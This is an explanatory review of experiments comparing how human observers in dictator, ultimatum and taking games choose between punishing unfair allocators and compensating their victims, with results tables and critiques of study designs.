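# Compensating Victims or Punishing Unfair Allocators: What Human Observers and AI Agents Choose, and What AI Enforcers Should Do

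## What choice do these experiments give the observer?

When one person treats another unfairly, a bystander can pay to make the wrongdoer worse off (third-party punishment) or pay to make the injured person better off (third-party compensation). Economists and psychologists study both responses in small games about money, where they can set what each response costs and what it achieves. Researchers can also put a language-model agent (an AI system built on a large language model that makes choices or takes actions) in the bystander's place. People who build AI systems to police other agents face a similar choice between repairing harm and penalising whoever caused it.

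### The dictator game and its observer

Most of these experiments start from the dictator game. One player, the allocator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give a second player, who must accept the split. In the related ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing, so the allocator may share out of fear of rejection.

An even split is the standard of fairness because the players are usually strangers and neither has earned a larger share. Participants seem to agree. In *Ethics in economic decision-making*, Leliveld (2009) asked 38 students in Leiden to rate how just each possible division of 100 chips would be. The average rating was 6.72 for an even split, 3.45 for a 60/40 split and 2.26 for an 80/20 split. An allocator who keeps much more than half therefore counts as unfair, and the recipient is the victim.

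Researchers add an observer to this game, who learns what the allocator did and has some money that the division does not affect. The observer can keep this money, spend part of it to lower the allocator's payoff (third-party punishment), or spend part of it to raise the victim's payoff (third-party compensation, which some papers call helping). The observer does not get back any money they spend, and the players are normally anonymous and do not meet again, so an observer who cared only about their own earnings would keep everything.

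### A worked example

Suppose the allocator keeps 80 of 100 units and the victim gets 20. The observer holds 50 and may spend 10. Each unit spent raises the victim's payoff or lowers the allocator's by three units, an impact ratio of 3. *An exploration of third parties' preference for compensation over punishment* (van Doorn, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2018) used these endowments and this ratio in a scenario about two players, Mark and Rick, and Leliveld used them with chips. Both studies let observers choose how much to spend, but this example fixes the amount at 10 to keep the arithmetic simple.

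| Observer's choice | Allocator | Victim | Observer | Gap between allocator and victim | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 80 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 150 |
| Spend 10 on punishment | 50 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 110 |
| Spend 10 on compensation | 80 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 170 |

Both responses halve the gap and leave their target with 50, the amount an even split would have given. Punishment destroys 30 units, while compensation adds 30, which the experimenter supplies. More generally, an observer who spends *x* at an impact ratio of *r* leaves a gap of 60 − *rx* with either response, until the gap closes. The allocator and the victim together hold 100 − *rx* after punishment and 100 + *rx* after compensation. So an observer who wanted only to shrink the gap would have no reason to favour one response over the other, while one who also cared about the two players' combined money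 would compensate.

The choice also affects how the observer's holdings compare with the others'. After punishing, the observer has 40, still more than the victim and now only 10 less than the allocator. After compensating, the observer has the least of the three. At this impact ratio, an observer who spends more than 7.5 units on compensation ends up with less than the victim.

### From a mixed choice to three separate options

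Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, wanted to know whether people would give up money over unfairness that someone else had suffered, because customers willing to do this might deter firms from making profits that are legal but unfair. In the first stage of their experiment, 161 psychology students at Cornell University each divided $20 with an anonymous classmate. They could either keep $18 and give $2, or split the money evenly, and about three quarters split it evenly. In the second stage, a student was matched with two others, one who had split evenly and one who had kept $18. The student could either take $5 and give $5 to the fair allocator, or take $6 and give $6 to the unfair one. The allocator who wasn't chosen got nothing.

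Seventy-four per cent gave up the extra dollar. In a repeat with another class, where the researchers paid all 32 participants according to their choices, 81% did. People will evidently pay something for fairness between others, but the experiment could not show whether they were paying to reward the fair allocator or to punish the unfair one, because the same choice did both. Participants also could not help a victim, since the person who received the $5 had been a fair allocator in the first stage rather than a victim of an unfair one.

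Turillo, Folger and colleagues (2002), in *Is virtue its own reward?*, separated reward from punishment by matching each participant with a single earlier allocator, fair or unfair. Rupp (2002), in *Factors Impacting Resource Allocation Decisions*, gives the payoffs. In the punishment condition, participants could split $12 evenly with the allocator, or take $5 and leave the allocator with nothing. In the reward condition, they could take $6 and leave the allocator with nothing, or split $10 evenly. Punishing or rewarding the allocator therefore cost the participant $1. Participants were more willing to pay this to reward a fair allocator than an unfair one, but they showed no strong tendency to pay to punish. According to Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien, in *Audience effects on moralistic punishment*, only 15% punished an unfair allocator, which was not significantly different from the share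 who punished a fair one.

The design may have lowered the figure. To punish, a participant had to keep all the money on offer, and Turillo and colleagues suspected that participants were reluctant to respond to one unfair division with another. They therefore ran a second study that added a third person. Participants could now take $6 and give $6 to the unfair allocator, or take $5 and give $5 to the third person. More participants gave up a dollar than in the first study, and it made no difference whether the third person had been fair earlier or came from an unrelated study. Someone from an unrelated study has done nothing to earn a reward, so these choices suggest a wish to deny money to the unfair allocator, though participants could act on it only by giving money to someone else.

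In 2004, the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher created what became the standard game. As Leliveld describes it, the allocator started with 100 points, the recipient with none and the observer with 50, and each point the observer spent took three from the allocator. Kurzban and colleagues report that 14 of 22 observers were willing to spend points. Observers spent 14 points on average against an allocator who gave nothing. Such an allocator still finished with about 58 points, more than the 50 an even split would have left.

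These observers could punish or do nothing, even if they would rather have helped the victim. Ohtsubo, Sasaki and colleagues (2018) note in *Within-Individual Associations among Third-Party Intervention Strategies* that later experiments typically kept this restriction, and that people may therefore look more punitive than they are. There were early exceptions. Ottone (2004), in *Transfers and Altruistic Punishments in Third Party Punishment Game Experiments*, let observers punish the allocator, help the recipient or do both, and tested whether the price of intervening affected their choice. Ottone (2005), in *Transfers and Altruistic Punishments in Solomon's Game experiments*, gave this kind of game its name. Leliveld later reversed the punishment-only game from 2004, letting observers compensate at the same ratio but not punish, and then offered both responses together. Observers who have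 both options often compensate.

### Variants of the design

The options a game offers can change how often observers punish. A game with only one response can show that people will pay for it, but not that they prefer it to an alternative. Van Doorn and colleagues gave 102 participants a choice between punishing and keeping the money, and gave another 102 the option to compensate as well. In the first group 15.7% punished, compared with 3.9% in the second. Some of the punishment in punishment-only games may therefore come from people who would have compensated if they could.

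When punishment and compensation are both available, the experimenter has to decide whether observers may combine them. A forced choice makes them pick one. If observers also cannot keep the money, the experiment shows which response they prefer, but it counts those who would have done neither as punishers or compensators. Leliveld and van Doorn and colleagues avoided this by letting observers choose between punishing, compensating and keeping the money; those who intervened then named an amount. Because observers could keep the money, the experimenter can tell whether a low rate of punishment means that they wanted to help or that they wanted to do nothing.

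Other experimenters let observers spend freely on both players. In the game that Ohtsubo and colleagues ran with Japanese students, the observer held 100 yen and could raise or lower either player's payoff by 2 yen for every yen spent. *Third-party responses to injustice* (Van Doorn and Brouwers, 2018) describes a 2011 experiment by Lotz and colleagues in which observers had similar freedom and the largest group both punished and compensated. If those observers had been forced to choose, each would have been recorded as preferring one response.

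In the 80/20 example, the observer starts 30 units behind the allocator, so they might pay to reduce the allocator's amount out of envy. Ohtsubo and colleagues gave the observer as much as the allocator had to divide, partly to rule out envy and partly so that a small budget would not limit anyone's choice. The impact ratio can also differ between punishment and compensation. Van Doorn and colleagues ran one version in which a dollar of punishment still removed three dollars but a dollar of compensation added only one. With those ratios, spending 10 units on compensation in the 80/20 example would raise the victim only to 30 and leave a gap of 50, while spending 10 on punishment would still cut the gap to 30.

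Some experimenters use the strategy method, in which the observer decides how to respond to every division the allocator might make before learning which one the allocator chose. The experimenter then applies the response that matches the actual division. This method provides responses even to divisions that allocators seldom choose, but it requires people to plan for unfairness they have not yet seen. Leliveld's students planned to spend about 8 chips on compensating the victim of an 80/20 split. Different students, who had been shown such a split, spent about 14, whether they could only compensate or only punish. These figures come from separate experiments, so the gap at most suggests that the method affects spending.

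Finally, the experiments differ in whether the money is real. The observers in Ohtsubo and colleagues' study took home what they did not spend, and the allocators were students at a distant university whose earnings depended on the outcome. Van Doorn and colleagues asked participants to imagine owning $50. In Leliveld's experiments, students were told that they could exchange their chips for money, but after the debriefing everyone received €2 for taking part. Van Doorn and colleagues argue that imaginary money should make punishment easier to choose, so a preference for compensation ought to be at least as strong when the costs are real. But imaginary money also makes generosity easier, which weakens the argument. Many studies of crime drop the cost altogether and ask people to rate how much an offender should be punished or a victim compensated, which measures approval of a response more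 than willingness to pay for it.

### Compensation, restitution, reward and restorative justice

Leliveld describes compensation as an attempt to make a victim "whole" by bringing them as close as possible to their position before the harm. The recipient in a dictator game had nothing to begin with, so the natural benchmark is the even split they did not get. Leliveld's observers often gave too little to reach it. When the allocator gave 20 chips or fewer, victims still averaged fewer than 50 chips after compensation.

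Restitution also repairs the victim's loss, but the offender pays for it. If the allocator in the worked example gave the victim 30 units, all three players would hold 50. The observer would spend nothing, and the total would stay at 150. An observer who can only punish and compensate cannot order restitution. The closest option is to spend 10 units on each response, which brings the allocator and the victim to 50 and leaves the observer with 30.

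A reward goes to someone for behaving well, whether or not anyone has suffered. The $5 that Kahneman and colleagues' participants gave to fair allocators and the payments that Ohtsubo and colleagues' observers could make to allocators who gave away more than half were both rewards. In practice, compensating can be hard to distinguish from giving. Van Doorn and colleagues showed some participants an allocator who always split the money evenly, and 22.8% still chose the option labelled as compensation, although the recipient had lost nothing.

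Van Doorn and Brouwers adopt the criminologist Howard Zehr's definition of restorative justice as a procedure in which the people with a stake in an offence, including the offender, work out together, as far as possible, what harms, needs and obligations it has created and how to address them. But an observer who tops up the victim's payoff decides alone, and the allocator keeps the 80 units without having to answer for them.

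In a broader sense, enforcement is restorative if it repairs the harm a violation caused, whether or not the violator takes part. It is retributive if it responds to the violation by making the violator worse off. Third-party compensation is therefore restorative in this sense, even though it is not restorative justice. Third-party punishment is retributive whatever the punisher's aim, even if that aim is deterrence, which means preventing violations by making the expected penalty larger than the gain.

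## How often do people compensate rather than punish?

In most experiments that offer observers both responses, those who step in compensate more often than they punish, sometimes by more than five to one. But in many of these experiments, more observers keep their money than do either. How much more often observers compensate than punish depends on whether they have to pick one response, may combine the two, or consider each separately.

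### Six experiments with one scenario

Van Doorn and colleagues made the largest set of comparisons, in six experiments based on the scenario in which Mark keeps $80 of $100, Rick gets $20 and the participant has an imaginary $50. The impact ratio was 3 except in one condition of Experiment 4. The participants in Experiment 2 were university students, and the sums were in euros. In the other five experiments, they were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

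| Experiment and condition | Compensated | Punished | Kept the money | Compensators as a share of those who intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: single game | 31.4% | 7.2% | 61.4% | 81% |
| 1: first of several games | 37.4% | 5.8% | 56.8% | 87% |
| 2: single game | 56.7% | 7.5% | 35.8% | 88% |
| 2: first of 20 games | 52.9% | 14.3% | 32.8% | 79% |
| 3: allocator always unfair | 39.0% | 20.0% | 41.0% | 66% |
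| 3: allocator always fair | 22.8% | 2.0% | 75.2% | 92% |
| 4: equal impact | 41.6% | 7.9% | 50.5% | 84% |
| 4: compensation has a third of the impact | 27.7% | 10.9% | 61.4% | 72% |
| 5: punish or keep | not offered | 15.7% | 84.3% | – |
| 5: all three options | 37.3% | 3.9% | 58.8% | 90% |
| 6: observer decides alone | 38.8% | 8.2% | 53.1% | 83% |
| 6: observer decides for a pair | 34.6% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 78% |
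| 6: observer says what a partner should do | 39.6% | 10.9% | 49.5% | 78% |

In the single-game condition of Experiment 1, 48 of 153 participants compensated and 11 punished, so about four in five of those who intervened chose compensation. Four other conditions posed the same basic choice, with one 80/20 split, all three options and equal impact. Of the 521 participants across all five conditions, 39% compensated, 7% punished and 54% kept the money. Among those who intervened, 85% chose compensation.

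Doing nothing, which meant keeping the money, was usually the most common choice. In nine of the eleven conditions with an unfair allocator and all three options, more people kept the money than compensated, though in Experiment 3 the gap was only two percentage points. The two exceptions were both in Experiment 2. Van Doorn and colleagues describe the pattern as very similar across their basic conditions, which is true of the balance between compensation and punishment but less true of how many people intervened, since 36% of the students kept the money compared with 50% to 61% of the online workers. The researchers suggest that some people may have felt it was not their place to interfere between strangers, so keeping the money does not necessarily show indifference.

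People who intervened named large sums. In the single game of Experiment 1, compensators spent $18.26 on average, which would raise Rick from $20 to about $75, past an even split and close to Mark's $80. This fits Leliveld's suggestion that people who see only one unfair division may try to bring the victim up to the allocator's level, because nothing reminds them of the 50/50 alternative. The 11 punishers named $27.20 on average, more than the $26.67 that would have left Mark with nothing, but there were too few of them to compare the two averages reliably.

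### Attempts to make punishment more attractive

People did not choose punishment more often than compensation in any of the three situations where Van Doorn and colleagues expected them to: when the allocator could be unfair again, when punishment did more than compensation to close the gap, and when somebody else would carry out the decision.

An observer who expects more games has a reason to punish early, because the allocator may then share more in later games. In Experiment 1, some participants read that Mark and Rick would play a series of games. In Experiment 2, the researchers specified 20 games and added that a coin toss had made Mark the allocator. Neither change had a statistically significant effect on people's choices. But Rick was the victim in every game, so a longer series also gave participants more reason to feel sorry for him.

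In Experiment 3, Mark therefore had a different victim each time. Participants read that he had given Tim $20, Michael $10 and Rick $20, and was now giving Daniel $20 in the fourth of ten games. Punishment rose to 20%, the highest rate in the series, but about twice as many participants (39%) compensated Daniel. The comparison group saw an allocator who always split evenly, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of repeated unfairness from that of unfairness itself. However, only about 7% of the online workers who faced a single unfair split in the other experiments punished, so a record of unfairness probably does make punishment more appealing.

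For half the participants in Experiment 4, compensation had only a third of the impact of punishment. In this group, 27.7% compensated, compared with 41.6% of the other half, while 10.9% punished, compared with 7.9% (11 people compared with 8). Most of the people who gave up on compensation seem to have kept the money. Those who still compensated spent more, $26.78 compared with $17.94, though Rick gained about half as much from it. The evidence for a shift is modest, because the difference was significant when comparing compensating with not compensating, but not when testing all three choices together. The experiment made punishment relatively stronger only by making compensation weaker. It did not test whether more people would punish if a dollar removed, say, six dollars from Mark.

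Experiment 6 introduced a second observer. Some participants read that they owned the $50 jointly with another person and would decide themselves how to use it. Others said how they would like the other person to use it, which spared them from punishing anyone directly. In every condition, 8% to 11% of participants favoured punishment and 35% to 40% favoured compensation.

These results show that compensation remained more common than punishment under quite different conditions. They are weaker evidence that the conditions don't affect punishment. With about 100 people in each group and so few punishers, an experiment would miss a real doubling of the punishment rate from 7% to 14% more than half the time. In Experiment 2, which had groups of about 70, the rate nearly doubled, from 7.5% to 14.3%, but the difference was not significant.

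### Taking compensation away

In Experiment 5, van Doorn and colleagues withheld the option to compensate from half the participants. Of these, 15.7% (16 of 102) punished, compared with 3.9% (4 of 102) of those who could compensate. The reported significance test compares all the choices in the two groups at once, so it would have given a significant result even if punishment had been equally common in both, because nobody in the restricted group could compensate. Comparing only the numbers who punished gives a p-value of about 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The fourfold ratio is imprecise, though, because a few more punishers among those who could compensate would have changed it considerably.

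Because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, the results also give a rough idea of what people do when they want to compensate but can't. In the full-choice group, 38 people compensated. The restricted group had 12 more people who punished and 26 more who kept the money than the full-choice group. If removing compensation affected only those who would have chosen it, about a third of them punished instead and two thirds kept the money.

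An experiment that offers only punishment can therefore make people look both more passive and more punitive than they are. In the restricted group, 84.3% kept the money, and a researcher who saw only that group might have concluded that these observers would not pay anything to correct the unfairness. In the group that could compensate, 41.2% paid to intervene.

Punishment-only experiments are still good evidence about situations where punishment is the only remedy. Van Doorn and Brouwers give the example of murder, where no one can fully compensate for the harm. For other situations, dividing the older results by four would not reliably correct them, because the rates differ too much between studies. In Fehr and Fischbacher's 2004 game, well over half of the observers punished.

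Chavez and Bicchieri (2013), in *Third-Party Sanctioning and Compensation Behavior*, found the same pattern in an ultimatum game. Observers who could add to or deduct from the players' payoffs rewarded equal outcomes, and after unfair ones they compensated the victims rather than punishing the perpetrators. They were willing to punish when they could not compensate. Changing the social context of the bargaining affected people's beliefs about whether an unequal outcome was fair, but not how much they punished, compensated or rewarded.

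The option to punish can also reduce spending on compensation. When Leliveld showed students an 80/20 split, those who could only punish and those who could only compensate each spent about 14 chips. Students who could do both spent about 10 chips on punishment and 9 on compensation, which was less on each response but more in total, at about 18 chips. Van Doorn and colleagues did not include a compensation-only group, so their experiment cannot show how many punishers would have helped the victim if that had been their only option.

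### Observers who may do both

In *Punitive versus compensatory reactions to injustice* (Lotz, Okimoto and colleagues, 2011), an allocator kept all of a €10 endowment. Observers, who each held €5, could spend their money on compensating the victim, punishing the allocator, both or neither. According to Van Doorn and Brouwers, 42.6% did both, 32% only compensated, 6.7% only punished and 18.5% did neither. In total, about three quarters of the observers compensated the victim and nearly half punished the allocator.

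Lotz (2010), a doctoral dissertation, contains an earlier account of the experiment, with 178 students and an impact ratio of 2. When the victim knew what the allocator had done, observers spent an average of €1.28 on compensation and €0.89 on punishment, enough to raise the victim from nothing to about €2.56 and lower the allocator from €10 to about €8.22. When the victim believed that a lottery had decided the outcome, the averages were €1.08 and €0.95. Observers spent more on compensation in both cases, but the difference was much smaller than the proportion of people who chose only one response would suggest.

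In *Prosocial consequences of third-party anger*, Van Doorn, Zeelenberg and colleagues (2018) found a similar mixture with a milder 60/40 split and imaginary money. Before seeing the split, about half of their 122 Dutch students described a time they had been angry, and the rest described an ordinary day. Across both groups, 42 students both compensated and punished, 31 only compensated, 5 only punished and 44 did nothing. Those who had described an ordinary day spent €2.51 out of €50 on compensation and €1.80 on punishment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

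In Leliveld's experiment with 80/20 splits, observers who could both compensate and punish showed no preference on average. Of the 22 students in that condition, 8 spent equal amounts on each, 8 spent more on punishment and 6 spent more on compensation.

### A forced choice that ended in a tie

Leliveld, van Dijk and van Beest (2012), in *Punishing and compensating others at your own expense*, reported that people high in empathic concern (a tendency to feel for others in misfortune) compensated the victim, while people low in it punished the offender. The fuller account in Leliveld shows no overall preference. Of 73 students who saw an 80/20 split, 27 compensated, 26 punished and 20 kept their chips. Van Doorn and colleagues nevertheless list this among the studies in which observers preferred compensation.

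The balance differed sharply between the two halves of the sample. Among the 37 students with higher scores for empathic concern, 19 compensated and 9 punished. Among the other 36, 8 compensated and 17 punished. (Van Doorn and Brouwers repeat a published figure of 54.4% for the more empathic students who compensated, but 19 out of 37 is 51%.)

It is unclear why these students punished so much more than van Doorn and colleagues' participants, since the split, the impact ratio and the three options were the same. The difference in samples, Dutch students for Leliveld and mostly American online workers for van Doorn and colleagues, is not enough to explain the gap. In a second experiment on third-party anger, van Doorn, Zeelenberg and colleagues put the Mark and Rick scenario to Dutch students. Of the 95 who read about the 80/20 split, 40.0% compensated, 7.4% punished and 52.6% kept the money,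 almost the same as the combined figures for the six-experiment series. Leliveld's students had filled in an empathy questionnaire earlier in the session, and they believed their chips were worth money. Either could have affected their choices, as could something else about the procedure.

### One offer at a time

A third kind of design has observers decide on compensation and punishment separately instead of choosing between them. In *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2024), 157 students in Beijing each made 300 decisions. In every round, the student held 50 tokens, saw how an allocator had divided 100, and could accept or refuse a single offer, such as paying 10 tokens to reduce the allocator's payoff by 15. Offers to help the victim and offers to punish the allocator came in separate blocks, with the same range of splits, prices and impact ratios.

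Students accepted 25% of the offers to help and 18% of the offers to punish. Both rates are low partly because a fifth of the rounds involved a roughly even split, which left observers little to correct, and a fifth of the offers would have cost all 50 tokens. The difference between the rates is more informative because the conditions were otherwise the same, and it was larger when each token had more impact. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 1,258 students from more than 60 countries and again found a preference for helping, but they note that some studies of more aggressive violations, such as theft, have found a preference for punishing.

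Students in Beijing received equal numbers of offers to help and to punish, and accepted about 1.4 offers to help for every offer to punish. In the five basic conditions of the Mark and Rick experiments, there were 5.7 compensators for every punisher. These ratios need not conflict. Suppose an observer would pay up to 12 units to help the victim and up to 10 to punish the allocator. This observer would accept both responses if each were offered separately at a price of 10, but would always compensate if asked to choose one. A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large majority, so it is better evidence of which response people favour than of how much more they value it.

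### Imaginary and real money

The table below compares the experiments that report how many people chose each response. It omits the Beijing study because that study reports shares of decisions rather than shares of people.

| Study | Observer's own money | Split | Only compensated | Only punished | Did both | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Doorn and colleagues, five basic conditions | Imaginary | 80/20 | 39% | 7% | Not allowed | 54% |
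| van Doorn, Zeelenberg and colleagues, forced choice | Imaginary | 80/20 | 40% | 7% | Not allowed | 53% |
| van Doorn, Zeelenberg and colleagues, free division | Imaginary | 60/40 | 25% | 4% | 34% | 36% |
| Leliveld and colleagues | Presented as real, but everyone received €2 | 80/20 | 37% | 36% | Not allowed | 27% |
| Lotz and colleagues | Real | 100/0 | 32% | 7% | 43% | 19% |

The most lopsided results come from experiments with imaginary money. According to a footnote by van Doorn and colleagues, the online workers in the Mark and Rick experiments received a flat payment of $0.10 to $0.25, regardless of what they did with their imaginary $50.

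Observers in two of the studies had real money at stake, and both studies found compensation ahead, so real costs evidently do not eliminate the preference for it. Lotz and colleagues' students kept whatever they did not spend. Wu and colleagues drew a tenth of each student's decisions at random and paid a base amount plus one yuan for each token the student had left, on average, in those decisions. These students, in Beijing, were also told that the allocators and victims would gain or lose money, but none did, because a computer had generated the divisions. Van Doorn and colleagues expected the preference to be at least as strong with real money, but the lead in both studies was smaller than in their own experiments. Neither study used a forced choice, though, and that difference alone could explain the smaller lead.

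Using real money also has no simple relation to how often observers do nothing. Only 18.5% of Lotz and colleagues' observers kept all their money, far fewer than in the experiments with imaginary money, but they had seen an allocator leave the victim with nothing and could spend as little as 50 cents. In Beijing, observers who could not choose how much to spend turned down three quarters of the chances to help and more than four fifths of the chances to punish.

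## When do observers prefer to punish?

Observers sometimes favour punishment, but most experiments that find this differ from the basic dictator game. The observer may pay nothing to intervene, the offender may take money that already belongs to the victim, or the offence may be a serious crime. In several of these studies, observers also did not have to choose between punishing and compensating, so the results are weaker evidence of a preference.

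### One option that does both

In *Fairness violations elicit greater punishment on behalf of another than for oneself* (2014), FeldmanHall, Sokol-Hessner and colleagues changed the ultimatum game so that the recipient could redistribute the money. After the allocator offers $1 out of $10, the recipient picks one of five outcomes.

| Option | Allocator | Victim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | $9 | $1 | $10 |
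| Split equally | $5 | $5 | $10 |
| Punish | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Compensate | $9 | $9 | $18 |
| Reverse | $1 | $9 | $10 |

In another version, an observer makes this choice for the victim. It costs the observer nothing and does not affect their own pay.

About nine in ten victims preferred to compensate themselves, even after a very unfair split, two of the researchers write in Scientific American's *Does the Justice System Neglect Forgiveness?* Observers leaned towards reversing the split. They did this significantly more often than victims did, according to PsyPost's *Compensation and punishment* (2014), a press release from New York University. The difference reappeared in a final series of experiments, in which more than 500 people played both victim and observer.

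These observers were both punishing the allocator and compensating the victim, because reversing gives the victim the same $9 as compensating does. An observer who cared only about punishment could have left both players with $1. The largest group of observers in the 2011 experiment by Lotz and colleagues also both punished and compensated.

The result is still good evidence that observers want to punish. Compensating leaves the players with equal amounts and a total of $18, while reversing the split leaves them $8 apart with a total of $10. Anyone who wanted equal payoffs or the largest total would compensate. Observers who reversed the split must have had some other reason to take $8 from the allocator, and the most obvious is that they thought the allocator deserved to lose it. They also gave up nothing to do so, whereas observers with a limited budget have less left for the victim if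 they punish.

Because victims and observers behaved differently, later authors can cite this study as evidence for or against a preference for punishment. Heffner and FeldmanHall (2019), in *Why we don't always punish*, list it among work showing that people do not always endorse punishment when they have alternatives. That describes the victims well, but the 2014 paper's title describes the observers.

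### How much compensation is enough

Heffner and FeldmanHall then varied the amount of compensation to find the point at which people stop punishing. In their first experiment, 150 online participants responded to unfair divisions of $1. In one kind of trial, they could either reverse the split or raise the victim's payoff by a set amount without changing the allocator's. After a 90/10 split, reversing gave the victim 90 cents and the allocator 10. The alternative left the allocator with 90 cents and gave the victim between 10 and 90 cents.

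When the participants were the victims, they preferred to reverse the split if the alternative gave them little. The share who reversed fell by almost 50 percentage points as the alternative approached 90 cents, and reversing was then no longer the more popular choice. If the regression measures compensation in ten-cent steps, as its coefficients suggest, a typical participant became indifferent between the two options only at about 88 cents, which is almost full compensation.

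This tipping point is limited evidence about punishment, because at any lower amount the victim also earned more by reversing. Someone who cared only about money would have reversed every time until the alternative paid 90 cents. A second kind of trial removed this problem by giving the victim 90 cents either way. Participants only had to decide whether the allocator should also lose an amount that ranged from 10 to 80 cents. Most chose not to impose the loss, and its size made no significant difference.

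The same participants made all of these choices again as observers, and Heffner and FeldmanHall report a similar pattern. This is hard to reconcile with the 2014 study, where observers could also choose full compensation but tended to reverse the split. The 2019 participants saw two options at a time instead of five and divided $1 instead of $10, but neither change obviously explains the difference. It is therefore uncertain how strongly observers want to punish once the victim is fully compensated.

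In a second experiment, 200 participants used sliders to set both players' final payoffs. As victims, they left the allocator with about 50 cents on average, however unfair the original split. The allocator would have received the same amount from an even split, so on average victims took away the unfair gain and little more. They also raised their own payoff by more than they lowered the allocator's, and the difference grew as the splits became more unfair. Victims have a financial reason to do this, so we can infer little about observers from this result.

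### Taking instead of sharing

An unfair allocator in a dictator game keeps money that the victim never had. In *Neurobiological Mechanisms of Responding to Injustice*, Stallen, Rossi and colleagues (2018) wanted a more serious violation, so they let one player take from another. They also call their task the Justice Game, although it is a different game. Both players start with 200 chips, and the Taker can take up to 100 from the other player. The observer also has 200 chips and can spend up to 100, at an impact ratio of 3.

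The 54 participants, all men, spent an average of 23.5 chips on punishing the Taker and 13.9 on compensating the victim. Half of them had inhaled oxytocin, a hormone that affects social behaviour, but this did not change average spending. Price does not explain why participants spent more on punishment, because both options had the same price. If the Taker took 75 chips, spending 25 would either remove the Taker's gain or repair the victim's loss.

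Taking could explain why these observers spent more on punishment. When Leliveld gave students only one way to respond to an unfair split, they spent about as much on punishment as on compensation. But the rounds of the taking game came in random order, and participants were themselves the victims in a third of them, so some of their anger may have carried over into the rounds they observed. The observers also punished and compensated in separate rounds, so they never had to choose between the two.

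*Neurocognitive mechanisms of reactions to second- and third-party justice violations* (Civai, Huijsmans and Sanfey, 2019) added that choice to the taking game. The 38 participants, mostly women, saw 40 rounds in which they could punish, compensate or do nothing, and 80 in which only one of the two responses was available. Punishment and compensation did not differ significantly, whether observers had one response available or both. When both were available, 19 people compensated more often and 14 punished more often. The other five never intervened as observers.

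Taking therefore does not reliably make observers favour punishment. Civai and colleagues kept the rounds in which participants were victims separate from those in which they were observers, and few of their participants were men. Either difference could explain the change. The sample was also small, so although 42% of the 33 people with a preference were punishers, the true share could plausibly be between about 27% and 59%.

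Participants in both taking experiments punished more as victims than as observers, the opposite of the 2014 result. Stallen and colleagues' participants spent 38.1 chips on punishment when a Taker had taken from them. But victims in these games could not compensate themselves, so they could respond only by punishing. The 2014 victims could recover the full $9 without hurting anyone, and most did. Observers also punish more often when they cannot compensate the victim.

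### Earned gains and shared losses

*Punish the Perpetrator or Compensate the Victim?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports the clearest preference for punishment in a game where observers had to choose. The observers, 75 students in Shanghai, each had 50 units and could punish, compensate or keep the money, with an impact ratio of 3. They learned that two players had worked equally hard on a task and together gained or lost 100 units, which one player then divided. An unfair allocator might keep 80 of the units gained or bear only 20 of the units lost.

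| What the players divided | Punished | Compensated | Kept the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gain | 72.7% | 16.4% | 10.9% |
| A loss | 23.6% | 68.7% | 7.7% |

These figures are average shares of each student's responses to unfair splits. The preference reversed when the same students moved from gains to losses.

Liu and colleagues suggest that observers see someone who divides a gain unfairly as deserving a penalty, and someone left with most of a loss as needing help. That could explain the difference between the two conditions, but not why these observers punished unfair gains so much more than observers in other studies, most of whom also saw gains. The reason may be that the players had earned the money. An allocator who keeps 80 units of a joint wage takes 30 that the other player worked for, which is closer to theft than keeping most of a gift from the experimenter. The study did not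 test this, because it did not compare earned with unearned money. Nationality is an unlikely explanation, because Wu and colleagues' students in Beijing accepted more offers to help than to punish.

The design may also have exaggerated the reversal. Each student saw both gains and losses, in random order, and may have settled on one response for gains and another for losses. When Liu and colleagues let other students only punish or only compensate, the two responses were about equally common. For gains, 48 students punished 86.4% of unfair splits, and another 46 compensated 84.2%. For losses, the rates were 93.1% for punishment and 93.5% for compensation.

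Preferences can also look different when researchers measure how much people spend instead of which response they choose. Students who could only punish spent more on average than those who could only compensate, for losses as well as gains. Yet students who could do either usually chose to compensate for losses. Galak and Chow describe a similar asymmetry in how people restore justice in *Compensate a little, but punish a lot*. Someone can compensate more often than they punish and still spend more each time they punish, so we can't tell which response people prefer from the average amount they spend on each.

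### Who the offender is

Observers may also respond to the offender's position or group. In *Punishing the privileged* (2020), online participants acted as observers in the 2014 version of the Justice Game, with $1 to redistribute. They punished selfish allocators more if the allocators had high status.

Observers might protect an offender from their own group, or they might punish that person more because the offence reflects badly on the other members. *The Importance of Unfair Intentions and Outcome Inequality for Punishment* cites research that supports the second possibility: punishing an offender from one's own group can help the group keep a positive identity and can improve the punisher's moral standing, especially if the offender knew the group's values. People have less desire to punish someone who has just joined the group or whose intentions are unclear. This research covers only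 punishment, and observers who punish members of their own group more harshly might also compensate the victims more generously, which would leave the balance between the two responses unchanged.

### Ratings of crimes

Much of the evidence that people want offenders punished comes from studies of crime, in which participants usually rate punishment and compensation at no cost to themselves. The subtitle of van Prooijen's *Retributive versus compensatory justice* (2010) refers to observers' preference for punishing in response to criminal offences. Van Doorn and Brouwers describe a 2015 study by Adams and Mullen in which observers still thought punishment was necessary after the victim had received compensation. They also cite a 2009 study by Gromet and Darley in which participants were highly concerned with punishing the offender but still thought the victim needed compensation.

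People favour punishment over compensation more strongly when the crime is more serious. In Heffner and FeldmanHall's third experiment, 271 participants rated punishment and compensation for 29 offences, from disorderly conduct to murder, on scales from −50 (none) to 50 (a lot). About half imagined being the victim and the rest judged as observers. Among those who imagined being the victim, the fitted averages for a crime of average severity were about 21 for punishment and 13 for compensation. They were about 42 and 28 for a crime one standard deviation more severe, and about 1 and −1 for a crime one standard deviation less severe. Heffner and FeldmanHall report a similar pattern among observers.

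These ratings don't show that people would rather punish serious offenders than help their victims, because participants didn't have to choose and could give both responses the maximum rating. The scales also lack a common unit. A rating of 40 might mean many years in prison on the punishment scale but a few thousand dollars on the compensation scale. People may also rate compensation lower for murder because they doubt that money can repair the harm, not because they care less about the victim.

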